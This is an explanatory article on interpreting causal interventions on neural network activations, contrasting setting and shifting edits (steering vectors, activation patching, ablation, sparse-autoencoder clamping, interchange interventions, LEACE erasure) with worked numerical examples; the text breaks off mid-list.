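# Setting and Shifting: How to Interpret Causal Interventions on a Neural Network's Activations

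## Interventions in a causal model and inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of calculations, arranged in layers. An activation is the vector of numbers it computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) of the input. In a causal intervention, a researcher changes an activation while the network is running, lets the rest of the calculation continue from the changed value, and compares the output with that of an unchanged run. Researchers do this to find out what the activation does, or to control the model, for instance to make it refuse fewer harmless requests or write in a friendlier tone.

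Some edits to a network's activations fix a quantity at a chosen value, so that the input no longer affects it. Others add an amount to the value the network computes. Statisticians and philosophers of science worked out this distinction before language models existed, for experiments on patients and economies, and their terms apply to networks with little change.

### A causal model with three variables

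A structural causal model is a list of variables with one equation for each. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes, plus a term U for every influence that the model leaves out. The function is the variable's mechanism. With social status, income and health as the variables, a model could look like this:

- status = U₁
- income = f(status, U₂)
- health = g(status, income, U₃)

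The model's graph has arrows from status to income, from status to health, and from income to health. An arrow means that the variable at its tail appears in the equation of the variable at its head. Unlike ordinary algebraic equations, the model's equations also assume that one mechanism can be disrupted while the others keep working as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls this autonomy. For example, somebody can change how people come by their income without changing how income affects health.

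The computer scientist Judea Pearl built his account of intervention on that assumption. His do-operator, written do(income = 50,000), replaces the equation for income with "income = 50,000" and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow from status to income. Health can still change, but only because it is an effect of income.

Setting a value is different from observing it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a population has equal numbers of people at five levels of status, from 0 to 4. Income in thousands of dollars is 20 + 10 × status, and health in points is 50 + 5 × status + income ÷ 10. The U terms for income and health are zero here. Someone with an observed income of 50 must have status 3, and so has a health of 70. If a government instead sets everybody's income to 50, average status stays at 2 and average health is 65. The five-point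 difference comes from status, which can be inferred from an observed income but not from an assigned one.

### Structural and parametric interventions

Pearl's operation is one of several ways to intervene. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2006) describes "hard" (structural) and "soft" (parametric) interventions. It represents each as a two-state switch that has no causes and acts directly on only one variable. When the switch is off, the system behaves as usual.

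What happens when it is on is easiest to see in the joint distribution, the function that gives the probability of every combination of values. For the three variables it splits into one factor per variable:

P(status) × P(income | status) × P(health | status, income)

A structural intervention on income replaces the middle factor with P(income | switch on), so income no longer depends on status. A parametric intervention replaces the same factor with P(income | status, switch on), so income still depends on status but follows a different rule. Both interventions leave the other two factors unchanged.

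A structural intervention can give different people different values. In a drug trial, for example, a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, so the treatment has a distribution of values that does not depend on the patients' age. Pearl's do-operator is the special case in which one value has probability 1.

Eberhardt and Scheines use income as an example. An experimenter could in principle assign incomes at random, but this would be enormously expensive, and it would be unethical to assign someone an income too small to live on while withholding their normal one. The experimenter could instead add $10,000 a year to what each person already earns. Income would then still depend on education, parental income and social status, but it would be $10,000 higher.

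Here are both experiments on the invented population, with income in thousands of dollars.

| Status | Income, health: undisturbed | Income, health: income set to 50 | Income, health: 10 added to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 52 | 50, 55 | 30, 53 |
| 1 | 30, 58 | 50, 60 | 40, 59 |
| 2 | 40, 64 | 50, 65 | 50, 65 |
| 3 | 50, 70 | 50, 70 | 60, 71 |
| 4 | 60, 76 | 50, 75 | 70, 77 |
| Average | 40, 64 | 50, 65 | 50, 65 |

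The averages in the last two columns are identical. An experimenter who reported only average health could not tell the two experiments apart, although one of them abolished the income gap between top and bottom and made the richest group slightly less healthy, while the other left the gap at 40 and helped everybody equally. (Which of the two is the better tool for discovering an unknown causal graph depends on the case.)

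Names for these interventions vary between authors. A setting intervention, which fixes a variable's value and cuts its dependence on its causes, is also called hard, structural, surgical, ideal or independent. Interventions that leave the dependence in place are called soft, parametric, conditional or dependent. A shifting intervention, which adds a constant, is only one kind of soft intervention. Doubling everyone's income would also be soft, as would a tax that halved the effect of status on income. Eberhardt and Scheines describe a continuum from harder to softer interventions, with structural at one end and parametric at the other.

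*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), an influential paper on neural networks, uses "soft" more broadly. There, a soft intervention replaces a mechanism with any other function, including a constant, so every hard intervention is also a soft one. The paper uses a separate word, "interventional", for an edit that builds the new mechanism from the old one, such as adding $10,000 to whatever the old rule would have paid.

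### The forward pass as a causal model

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the forward pass of a small network as three structural equations:

- H₁ = f₁(X)
- H₂ = f₂(H₁)
- Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. The network's equations have the same form as the equations for income and health. Only the input comes from outside the network, and nothing inside it is random, so a given input under a given intervention always produces the same activations and output.

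A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has many more equations of the same kind. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its layout. The model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, called the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer and an MLP layer. Every layer takes a linear projection of the running vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its own result back to the stream. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each token that could come next, and the scores determine the probabilities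 of those tokens.

Attention heads connect the positions by taking information from one token's residual stream and adding it to another's. In a language model of this type, information only flows forward through the text, so the direct causes of the residual stream at layer 20 above the fifth token are the streams at layer 19 above tokens one to five. Its upstream causes are everything that feeds into those: the prompt, the earlier layers and the earlier tokens. The downstream computation is whatever the network calculates afterwards from the edited point.

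The additive layout matters for interventions because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information added to the stream persists unless a later layer removes it. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 therefore reaches layer 30 in the same way as layer 20's own output.

This causal model differs from the one about income in two ways. First, the transformer's functions are stored in a file, whereas nobody knows the true function that links income to health, and economists have to estimate it from data. Second, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the edit and attribute every difference in the logits to the edit, whereas nobody can observe the same person in the same year both with and without the extra $10,000. Chance enters only when the software draws the next token from the probabilities, and the researcher can turn off this sampling or fix the random seed. Geiger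 and colleagues write that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest parts "with perfect precision and accuracy", in contrast to weather, brains and economies.

*Causal Abstraction* explains that experiments are still needed because the known facts are about weights and vectors, which explain every output but help almost nobody understand it. People want a higher-level description whose variables are things like the sentiment of the text or the person a pronoun refers to. A causal variable in this sense is a quantity inside the network that later computation uses according to what it stands for. The weights are not labeled, so whether and where the network has such a variable for sentiment is an empirical question.

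An intervention should act directly on only one variable, which is hard to ensure at this higher level. Code that edits a residual stream changes only the chosen numbers, but those numbers may carry information about the topic, the language and the writer's formality as well as the sentiment. It is therefore much less certain that the edit changes only the sentiment.

### Adding a vector and patching an activation

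The best-known way of shifting an activation is to add a steering vector. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), slightly simplified, the edit is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at some layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and the number α sets the strength. The network continues from h′ as though its own layers had produced it.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, obtained v from two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They padded the prompts to the same number of tokens, ran the model on each, recorded the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model processed an unrelated prompt. The unedited model continued "I hate you because" with an insult.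 With the love vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

Two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one, and the difference between their activations picks up all of them. The more usual recipe is therefore to average over many examples. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses as a baseline, collects one set of texts that show a behaviour and another set that show its opposite. The steering vector is the mean activation on the first set minus the mean activation on the second:

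v = mean(h on positive examples) − mean(h on negative examples)

Accidental differences between the two sets tend to cancel, but systematic differences stay in the vector. This kind of additive steering is also called "diff-in-means steering", as in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026).

The steering vector corresponds to the $10,000. If two prompts A and B give activations h(A) and h(B), then after steering with the same α and v the difference between them is

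h′(A) − h′(B) = h(A) − h(B)

because αv cancels. Everything that distinguished the prompts at that point still does. Had the researcher set the activation to one fixed vector, the difference would be zero. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write that second kind of edit with Pearl's operator, as do(h := h̃), where h̃ is the chosen value and the rest of the computation stays intact.

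In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one prompt, stores an activation, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation during a run on another prompt. The substituted piece can be a whole layer, an attention head, a single neuron or a subspace (a set of directions in the activation). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes many forms of patching as special cases of subspace patching.

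Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". A researcher copies an activation from the first run into the second and looks at whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Asiaee gives the standard score for such an experiment, the share of the behaviour that the patch recovers:

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) ÷ (g_clean − g_corrupted)

Here g is a measure of the output, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The clean run supplies the activation, and the corrupted run receives it. If g is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, recovery is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The Colosseum prompt no longer affects the patched activation, but it still affects every part of the network that the researcher did not patch.

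### From a changed output to the unedited model

Suppose a researcher adds a vector to a chat model and the model starts refusing harmless requests. Adding the vector caused the refusals, and anyone with the weights, the vector and the prompts can repeat the result. Joshi and colleagues hold that such an experiment supports the claim that intervening at that place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. Geiger and colleagues are similarly cautious about steering, which can produce activations that no real input would. Researchers may learn from it how to control a network's reasoning without learning how the network reasons. Two runs that end in the same answer may also have reached it by different computations, a possibility that Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What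 a Model Computes From?*

The edited run belongs to a slightly different model, in which one mechanism has been replaced, but the researcher usually wants to know about the original. The difficulty is working out what the researcher can learn about the original model when an edit changes the output.

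## Writing down an edit as a causal operation

Before working out what an experiment shows about the original network, a researcher has to write down which quantity the edit changes and whether that quantity's new value still depends on the input. The name of a technique is rarely enough to classify an edit, because some edits neither set nor shift a quantity, and a single edit can set one quantity while leaving others free to vary.

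### Edits along one direction

Suppose a network's activations have only two numbers, and prompts A and B produce

h(A) = (3, 1) and h(B) = (−1, 2)

The researcher wants to edit the activation along the direction r = (1, 0), the first axis. The component of an activation h along r is the dot product r · h, provided r has length 1. Here the component is 3 for A and −1 for B, a gap of 4. In a real model, r would have nonzero entries along thousands of axes, but the arithmetic is the same.

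| Edit | Formula | Prompt A | Prompt B | Gap along r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | 4 |
| Adding 4 | h + 4r | (7, 1) | (3, 2) | 4 |
| Direction ablation | h − (r · h)r | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Fixing at 2 | h − (r · h)r + 2r | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Doubling | h + (r · h)r | (6, 1) | (−2, 2) | 8 |

Adding 4 is ordinary steering, which shifts the component. Fixing sets the component, and ablation is fixing at zero. Doubling the component, like doubling everyone's income, is a soft intervention but not a shift. None of these edits changes the second number, so the two prompts still differ there even after ablation. Ablating a direction therefore sets one component and leaves the rest of the activation dependent on the prompt.

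Every formula in the table adds some multiple of r. Fixing at 2 adds −1 to A's activation and +3 to B's. On prompt A alone, nobody could tell it from subtracting 1. The difference between setting and shifting lies in whether the amount added depends on the current value, and it takes at least two prompts to see it. For edits like these, the new component is always

new = m × old + b

A shift has m = 1, a setting intervention has m = 0, and doubling has m = 2. An edit with m = 0.5 halves the prompt's influence, so it falls partway along the continuum from softer to harder interventions that Eberhardt and Scheines describe. A negative m reverses the influence. *MidSteer* (2026) introduces such an edit, concept switching, which changes the sign of the covariance between the activation and a concept. In this example, multiplying the first component by −1 would do that, giving −3 for A and 1 for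 B.

A plus sign in a method's formula is therefore no guarantee of a shift. The method in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) replaces the fixed steering vector with one that it computes from the current activation, so different inputs receive different additions. Shih and colleagues go further. They trained a model to keep track of a state that includes a hidden bit, recorded the mean activation for each state, and then edited single runs by adding the difference between two of these means, projected onto a small subspace:

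h′ = h + proj(mean for the target state − mean for the current state)

If the target is the current state, the edit adds nothing. Otherwise it adds the average difference between the two states, so in any one run it moves the bit to a chosen value. In the experiment, the target bit was always the opposite of the current one, so across prompts the edited bit still depended on the input, but in reverse.

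### Choosing the value to fix

Direction ablation fixes the component at zero, and zero may mean nothing in particular. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from the origin and that the usual level of a behaviour in a network is not "none". Their alternative, affine concept editing, takes its reference points from examples. Let r⁻ be the mean activation on texts without the behaviour, r⁺ the mean on texts with it, and r = r⁺ − r⁻, which now has whatever length the data give it. The edit is

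h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(r⁻) + αr

where proj takes the part of a vector that lies along r. If r⁻ is (1, 1) and r⁺ is (5, 1), then α = 0 fixes the first component at 1 for both prompts and α = 1 fixes it at 5. Fixing at 2 corresponds to α = 0.25. This is a setting intervention whatever α is. When α is zero, steering by addition leaves the activation alone, whereas affine concept editing still overwrites the component with its average on texts that lack the behaviour.

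Marshall and colleagues call a steering method standardized if its parameter determines how strongly the behaviour appears, regardless of the prompt. Addition is not standardized because it applies the same shift however much of the behaviour the model already shows. Setting the component helps, but standardization was imperfect in their experiments and cannot be guaranteed, because the rest of the activation still carries information about the prompt.

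### Replacing whole activations

When a researcher patches A's whole activation into a run on B, the activation at that point becomes (3, 1) whatever the receiving prompt is. That is a setting intervention on the entire vector. So are three common ablations that Geiger and colleagues list, which differ only in the replacement value:

- Zero ablation uses h′ = 0, which is (0, 0) for both prompts.
- Mean ablation uses the average activation over a data set. If the data set is just A and B, that is (1, 1.5).
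- Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, chosen at random.

Resample ablation produces many different values, but it still counts as setting because the draw doesn't depend on the current input, just as a coin flip that assigns treatment in a drug trial doesn't depend on the patient. The draw does depend on the input in some cases of causal scrubbing, a method for testing a hypothesis about what parts of a network encode. In these cases, replacements come only from inputs that agree with the current one on a chosen variable. If the variable is sentiment, the replacement for a happy text comes from another happy text. The new activation then depends on the input only through its sentiment, provided the draw is otherwise random.

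Geiger and colleagues also count adding random noise to an activation as an ablation. The noise obscures the input's influence without removing it, so by the test used here this edit is a shift by a random amount. The term "activation patching" is also used loosely, so an edit's formula is a safer guide than its name. Some authors use the term only for copying activations between runs, others include ablations, and at least one group includes arbitrary transformations of the activation.

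The formula also has to specify the layers and token positions where the edit applies. If a researcher ablates a direction at a single token position, attention heads can bring the same information in from other positions, and a later layer can write it again. Marshall and colleagues edit every token at the output of one layer, so that nothing in the residual stream can bypass the edit. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) ablates a direction at all layers and positions, but adds a vector at only one layer.

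Additions accumulate when repeated, but ablations that set a component to a fixed value do not. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a vector at each of three layers, at every token position and every generation step. The residual stream carries earlier additions forward, so adding 4 along the same direction at three layers moves the component by 12, not counting how the layers themselves respond. An ablation that sets the component to 2 at each of the three layers leaves it at 2.

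### Clamping a sparse-autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as combinations of directions they hope to be able to interpret. It approximates each activation, as the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series by the AI company Anthropic, explains, with a sum of "feature directions", only a few of which are active for any given input:

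h = f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + b + e(h)

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(h) is its strength in this activation, b is a constant vector, and e(h) is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Clamping, as *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it, holds one feature's strength at a constant, high to amplify the feature and low to dampen it. For feature 1 and a constant c, the edit is

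h′ = h + (c − f₁(h))d₁

Clamping feature 1 sets its strength in the sum, but not necessarily the activation's component along d₁, because there are usually far more features than dimensions and their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose d₁ is (1, 0) and another feature, with direction (0.6, 0.8), has strength 1 on one prompt and 2 on another. With feature 1 clamped at 2 and all remaining terms at zero, the activation's first component is 2.6 on the first prompt and 3.2 on the second. A later layer that uses this component would still receive some information about the prompt.

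The way a researcher picks the constant can make the feature's value depend on the input again. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) note that the same constant may have drastically different effects on different tokens and prompts, so they set the chosen feature to α times the value of the strongest feature in the current activation. With α = 2, the chosen feature is set to 6 on a token whose strongest feature is 3, and to 20 on a token whose strongest feature is 10. This may well be better for control, but it no longer sets the feature to the same value for every input.

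The effect of an edit also depends on which activation the rest of the network receives. The formula above adds a change to the original activation, so it keeps e(h), the part the autoencoder missed. Bhalla and colleagues instead replace the activation with the one decoded from the edited strengths. This sets e(h) to zero for every input, which is an additional setting intervention. Running the network with the reconstruction but no clamping would show how much of the effect comes from removing e(h).

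### Interchange interventions on a learned subspace

An interchange intervention is a patch that tests whether a part of the network plays the role of a particular variable in an algorithm. The researcher runs the network on a base input but gives the chosen part the values it would have on a source input.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm uses one variable per pair to record whether its shapes match, then outputs whether the two variables agree. Suppose the base input is two squares and two triangles, for which the answer is True, and the source input's second pair is a triangle and a pentagon. If certain neurons hold the variable for the second pair, copying their values from the source run into the base run should change the network's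 answer to False. The researcher repeats this over many pairs of inputs and variables. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm give the same output after corresponding interventions.

The edit sets the chosen neurons, since the base input no longer affects them. But a network may spread one variable across several neurons. In another of their examples, two binary inputs x₁ and x₂ feed two neurons through a rotation of 20 degrees:

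- y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Together the neurons hold both inputs exactly, but neither neuron holds x₁ on its own, and fixing y₁ would disturb the information about both inputs. To set x₁ to 0 and leave x₂ alone, the researcher has to change both neurons to values that depend on x₂: (0.34, 0.94) if x₂ is 1 and (0, 0) if x₂ is 0. In the rotated coordinates, the same edit sets one number and leaves the other unchanged.

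A distributed interchange intervention works in such coordinates. It rotates the activation, swaps in some coordinates from the source run, and rotates back. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the chosen subspace, the edit is

h′ = h(base) + QQᵀ(h(source) − h(base))

This is a setting intervention on the numbers Qᵀh. With the first axis as the subspace, B as the base and A as the source, it gives (−1, 2) + (4, 0) = (3, 2). Neither prompt produces that combination by itself, which is why patches like this can create misleading effects.

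Distributed alignment search looks for the subspace by starting with a rotation and a proposed algorithm and running many distributed interchange interventions. It adjusts the rotation to bring the network's outputs closer to those the algorithm gives under the same interventions. Training changes which quantity the edit acts on, but each individual run uses a fixed rotation and is still an ordinary case of setting.

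### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure tries to remove information about a label, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, while changing the activation as little as possible. Linear erasure removes the information that linear classifiers can use, where a linear classifier predicts the label from weighted sums of the activation's numbers. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equivalently, every number in the activation must have zero covariance with the label.

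Many edits meet this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine one (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that moves the activations least on average, measured by squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

μ is the mean activation. W whitens the data, which means it transforms them to have equal variance in all directions and no correlations. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened data covary with the label, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from h. A proof in *MidSteer* shows that if the data already have mean zero and are white, ablating the concept's direction is a special case of this formula.

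On correlated data the two edits differ. Suppose that over a large data set both numbers have mean 0, the first has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Suppose also that the means of two classes differ only along the first axis. LEACE then subtracts the difference between the first and second numbers from the first number:

- A: (3, 1) becomes (1, 1)
- B: (−1, 2) becomes (2, 2)

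Direction ablation would give (0, 1) and (0, 2). After LEACE, the first number still varies with the input because it now equals the second. LEACE sets the difference between them to 0 for every prompt. It keeps the part of the first number that the second one predicts, because that part has no covariance with the label. Its change is therefore smaller than direction ablation's, with an average squared size of 1 instead of 2.

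A label with k classes generally requires setting k − 1 such quantities. To erase an 18-class part-of-speech label from the activations of BERT, an older language model, LEACE reduced their rank by 17. An earlier iterative method reduced the rank by 360 and still did not fully erase the label.

None of these edits sets the concept itself. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) emphasizes that linear erasure does not make the activation independent of the label, so a nonlinear predictor may still recover the label. For example, one number in the activation might be 1 for every formal text, and 0 or 2 equally often for informal ones. Both classes then have a mean of 1, so LEACE has nothing to remove from that number, yet checking whether it equals 1 identifies every formal text. A transformer's later layers are nonlinear and could do the same. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can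 prevent such recovery in general without badly damaging the activation, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

Concept scrubbing erases a concept throughout a network by applying LEACE at every layer. It fits the formula for the first layer, edits the activations, runs the next layer on the edited activations, and only then fits that layer's formula. Fitting all the formulas on the unedited network might not work, because each edit changes the means and covariances of the activations in later layers.

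### Hard interventions, soft interventions and interventionals

All these edits fit Geiger and colleagues' distinction between hard interventions, soft interventions and interventionals. If F is the mechanism that computes a variable from the values u of its upstream causes, the edited mechanism F′ takes one of these forms:

- Hard: F′(u) = c, a constant.
- Soft: F′(u) = g(u), any chosen function.
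- Interventional: F′ is whatever a chosen rule returns when given F.

Soft interventions are the special case in which the rule ignores F. Steering by addition gives

F′(u) = F(u) + αv

and this is an interventional because F appears on the right-hand side. The researcher specifies only the αv. The software runs the old mechanism first and adds the vector to whatever comes out.

For one particular network, a researcher could write out F(u) + αv in full and call it a soft intervention. This would produce the same edited network as the interventional, and the two would differ only when applied to a different mechanism, such as one that has already been edited. In Geiger and colleagues' example, X is a digit and Y is True if X is greater than 5. A soft intervention could replace Y's rule with "True if X is at most 5", while an interventional could negate whatever Y's current rule returns. Applied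 once, they give the same model. Applying the soft intervention a second time changes nothing further, but applying the negation again restores the original rule.

Fixing a component is also an interventional on the whole vector, because the old mechanism still supplies the rest of the activation. But it shares two properties of hard interventions that Geiger and colleagues single out. Hard interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a later hard intervention on the same variable overrides an earlier one. Similarly, the first and second components can be fixed in either order, and fixing the first component at 2 and then at 5 is the same as fixing it at 5. Adding 2 and then 5 to a component adds 7 in total, so a later addition does not override an earlier one.

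Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with decimal digits. Changing the tens digit to 9 turns 347 into 397 and 812 into 892. The new number still depends on the old one, but its tens digit doesn't. When a family of edits has both properties, they treat the edits as hard interventions on a new set of variables, in this case the digits. The same reasoning justifies calling direction ablation a setting intervention on a component.

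### Why the verdict depends on the level of description

The same edit can shift a variable in a detailed model and set the corresponding variable in a simpler one. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that multiplies two integers and a simpler model that represents only whether each integer is even. Doubling one of the integers is a soft intervention in the detailed model, because its new value still depends on the original, but a hard intervention in the simpler model, because its new value is always even.

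The same can happen with steering. Suppose a later layer uses only the sign of the first component, which is 3 for A and −1 for B. Adding 4 gives 7 and 3, so both are now positive and the layer can no longer distinguish the prompts. The edit shifts the component and, for these two prompts, sets its sign to positive. A prompt with a component of −10 would end up at −6 and stay negative, so the edit sets the sign only for inputs whose component starts above −4.

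Large shifts have a similar effect on almost everything downstream. A transformer layer usually rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. The table shows the two activations, each divided by its length, which is a simple version of that rescaling.

| Amount added along r | Prompt A, rescaled | Prompt B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.95, 0.32) | (−0.45, 0.89) |
| 4 | (0.99, 0.14) | (0.83, 0.55) |
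| 100 | (1.00, 0.01) | (1.00, 0.02) |

Before rescaling, the gap along r is exactly 4 in every row. When the researcher adds 100, the next layer receives almost the same vector for both prompts, as if the researcher had replaced the whole activation with a constant. In experiments by Shih and colleagues, the effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change between the compared prompts in one model, and 26 times as long in another. The formula h + αv doesn't show whether the prompt still has much influence at such strengths, so researchers need to measure it.

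### What do(h := h + αv) means

In Pearl's do-operator, the value after the equals sign comes from outside the model. Writing steering as do(h := h + αv) departs from this usage, because the new value depends on the h that the network computes. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), which concerns how loan applicants can improve their prospects, keeps the do-operator for values imposed from outside and writes an additive shift as a changed equation that preserves every arrow into the variable.

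In do(h := h + αv), the h on the right stands for the value the old mechanism would have produced. The notation makes sense as an assignment in a computer program, where the new h overwrites the old one. As an equation, h = h + αv has no solution unless αv is zero. A clearer version names the mechanism:

replace h = F(u) with h = F(u) + αv

The notation correctly indicates that the network continues from the shifted value and that the other mechanisms stay the same. It does not mean that the edit makes h independent of the prompt. On a single prompt, shifting and setting are equivalent because h is one known vector. For example, adding 4 to A's first component is the same as setting it to 7. Over a set of prompts, do(h := h + αv) imposes a different value for each prompt, and those values depend on the original mechanism.

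The difference matters when a researcher edits two places at once. In the invented population from the previous section, each step of status adds 10 to income. Raising everybody's status by one step and adding 10 to their income raises income by 20, because the higher status also adds 10 through the income equation. Setting status to 3 and income to 50 gives an income of exactly 50. Likewise, if a researcher adds one vector at layer 10 and another at layer 20, the first still affects the layer-20 activation. But if the second edit is a patch that replaces the whole layer-20 activation at a position, it erases the first edit's contribution there.

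## Choosing between setting and shifting

Whether to set an activation or shift it depends on what the researcher wants to know. The two edits give the same estimate of an effect when the output responds linearly to the activation, but different estimates when it doesn't.

### A linear example

Suppose a feature U of the prompt, such as its number of polite phrases, determines one component H of an activation, and both contribute to an output score Y:

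- H = U
- Y = H + 2U

The term 2U stands for every path from the prompt to the output that bypasses H, such as those through other components or token positions. The table gives H and Y for three prompts.

| U | Unedited | H set to 1 | H set to 2 | 1 added to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 6 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 |

In the unedited runs, Y rises by 3 for each unit of H. H causes only 1 of those 3, and the other 2 appear because prompts with a higher H also have a higher U. Setting H to 2 instead of 1 raises Y by 1 on every prompt, which is the true effect. The runs with H set also show how much of the prompt's influence bypasses H, because Y still rises by 2 for each unit of U when H is fixed.

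Adding 1 to H also raises Y by 1 on every prompt, compared with the unedited run. Adding d gives Y = 3U + d. But across runs shifted by the same d, Y still rises by 3 for each unit of H, because H is now U + d and so Y = 3H − 2d. A researcher who steers a model on many prompts and then plots the output against H across the steered runs will find the same misleading slope as without steering. Measuring the effect of H requires comparing runs that differ in d, preferably on the same prompt.

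If the researcher picks d at random for each run, the slope of Y on d is 1 on average even when no two runs share a prompt. Eberhardt and Scheines point out that economists use outside sources of variation, called instrumental variables, in the same way.

Setting and shifting agree here because H has the same effect everywhere. For a linear equation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "setting X to a value gives this Y" and "changing X by dx changes Y by a times dx" as two ways of stating one causal claim. In the non-linear case, the change in Y can depend on the values of Y's other causes, so any statement of the effect has to specify those values.

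### An example with a threshold

Let Y be 1 if H exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise. Without intervention, H is −1 on prompt A and 3 on prompt B.

| Edit | Prompt A: H, Y | Prompt B: H, Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Adding 2 | 1, 0 | 5, 1 |
| Adding 4 | 3, 1 | 7, 1 |
| Setting to 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Setting to 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |

Adding 2 to H doesn't change Y on either prompt, even though only H affects Y. Adding 4 changes Y on prompt A. On prompt B, H is already above the threshold, so no positive shift can change Y. Setting H to 3 rather than 0 changes Y from 0 to 1 on both prompts.

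A researcher who tried only the shift of 2 might conclude that H doesn't matter. One who added 4 on a large collection of prompts would report the share of prompts that flipped, meaning those whose H was above −2 and at most 2. That share depends on the collection as much as on the mechanism, and with different prompts it could be anything from 0 to 100%. But someone who plans to deploy the steering vector on similar prompts needs that number, and the runs with H set to 0 and 3 don't provide it.

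Increasing the size of the shift also shows how close each prompt is to a change in output. Prompt A's output flips once the added amount exceeds 3, and prompt B's flips when the researcher subtracts 1 or more. Either result, combined with that prompt's natural value of H, shows that the threshold is 2.

Setting can miss an effect too. Setting H to 3 would give the same output as setting it to 5, and setting it to 0 would give the same output as setting it to 1. The choice of baseline also matters. Compared with the unedited run, setting H to 3 changes the output only on prompt A, and setting it to 0 changes the output only on prompt B.

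| What the researcher wants to know | Edit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output depend on H while the prompt stays the same? | Set H to several values | Between values, on each prompt |
| How much of the prompt's influence goes around H? | Set H to one value | Between prompts |
| What does adding a given amount do to the model's behaviour? | Shift H | With the unedited run, on each prompt |
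| How far is each prompt from a different output? | Shift H by increasing amounts | Between amounts, on each prompt |

In a non-linear network, the answer to the second question can depend on the value at which the researcher fixes H.

### Finding an unknown causal graph

In both examples, we assumed that we knew the direction of every arrow. Eberhardt and Scheines asked how many experiments a scientist needs when any of N variables might cause any other. In each experiment, the scientist chooses which variables to intervene on, then makes enough observations to learn every statistical dependence that results.

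| Intervention | One variable per experiment | Several variables at once |
|---|---|---|
| Structural (setting) | N − 1 | log₂(N) + 1 |
| Parametric (such as shifting) | N − 1 | 1 |

With 16 variables, the number of experiments is 15 for either kind of intervention if each experiment has a single target. If an experiment can have several targets, the number falls to 5 for structural interventions and 1 for parametric ones.

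Structural interventions need more experiments because they remove some of the arrows the scientist is looking for. Suppose A causes B, and both cause C. If the scientist assigns values of C at random, C becomes independent of A and B, just as it would be if neither affected it. The scientist needs a second experiment, which randomizes A, to tell the two cases apart.

Parametric interventions avoid this loss. If two variables X and Y stay dependent no matter which other variables the analysis holds constant, one of them must directly cause the other. To find out which, the scientist can add random amounts to X. These amounts will correlate with Y if X causes Y, but not if Y causes X. Additions to different variables don't interfere with one another, so the scientist can apply independent random additions to N − 1 variables at once and work out every arrow from a single data set.

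The results depend on several assumptions:

- The joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, and the graph has no loops.
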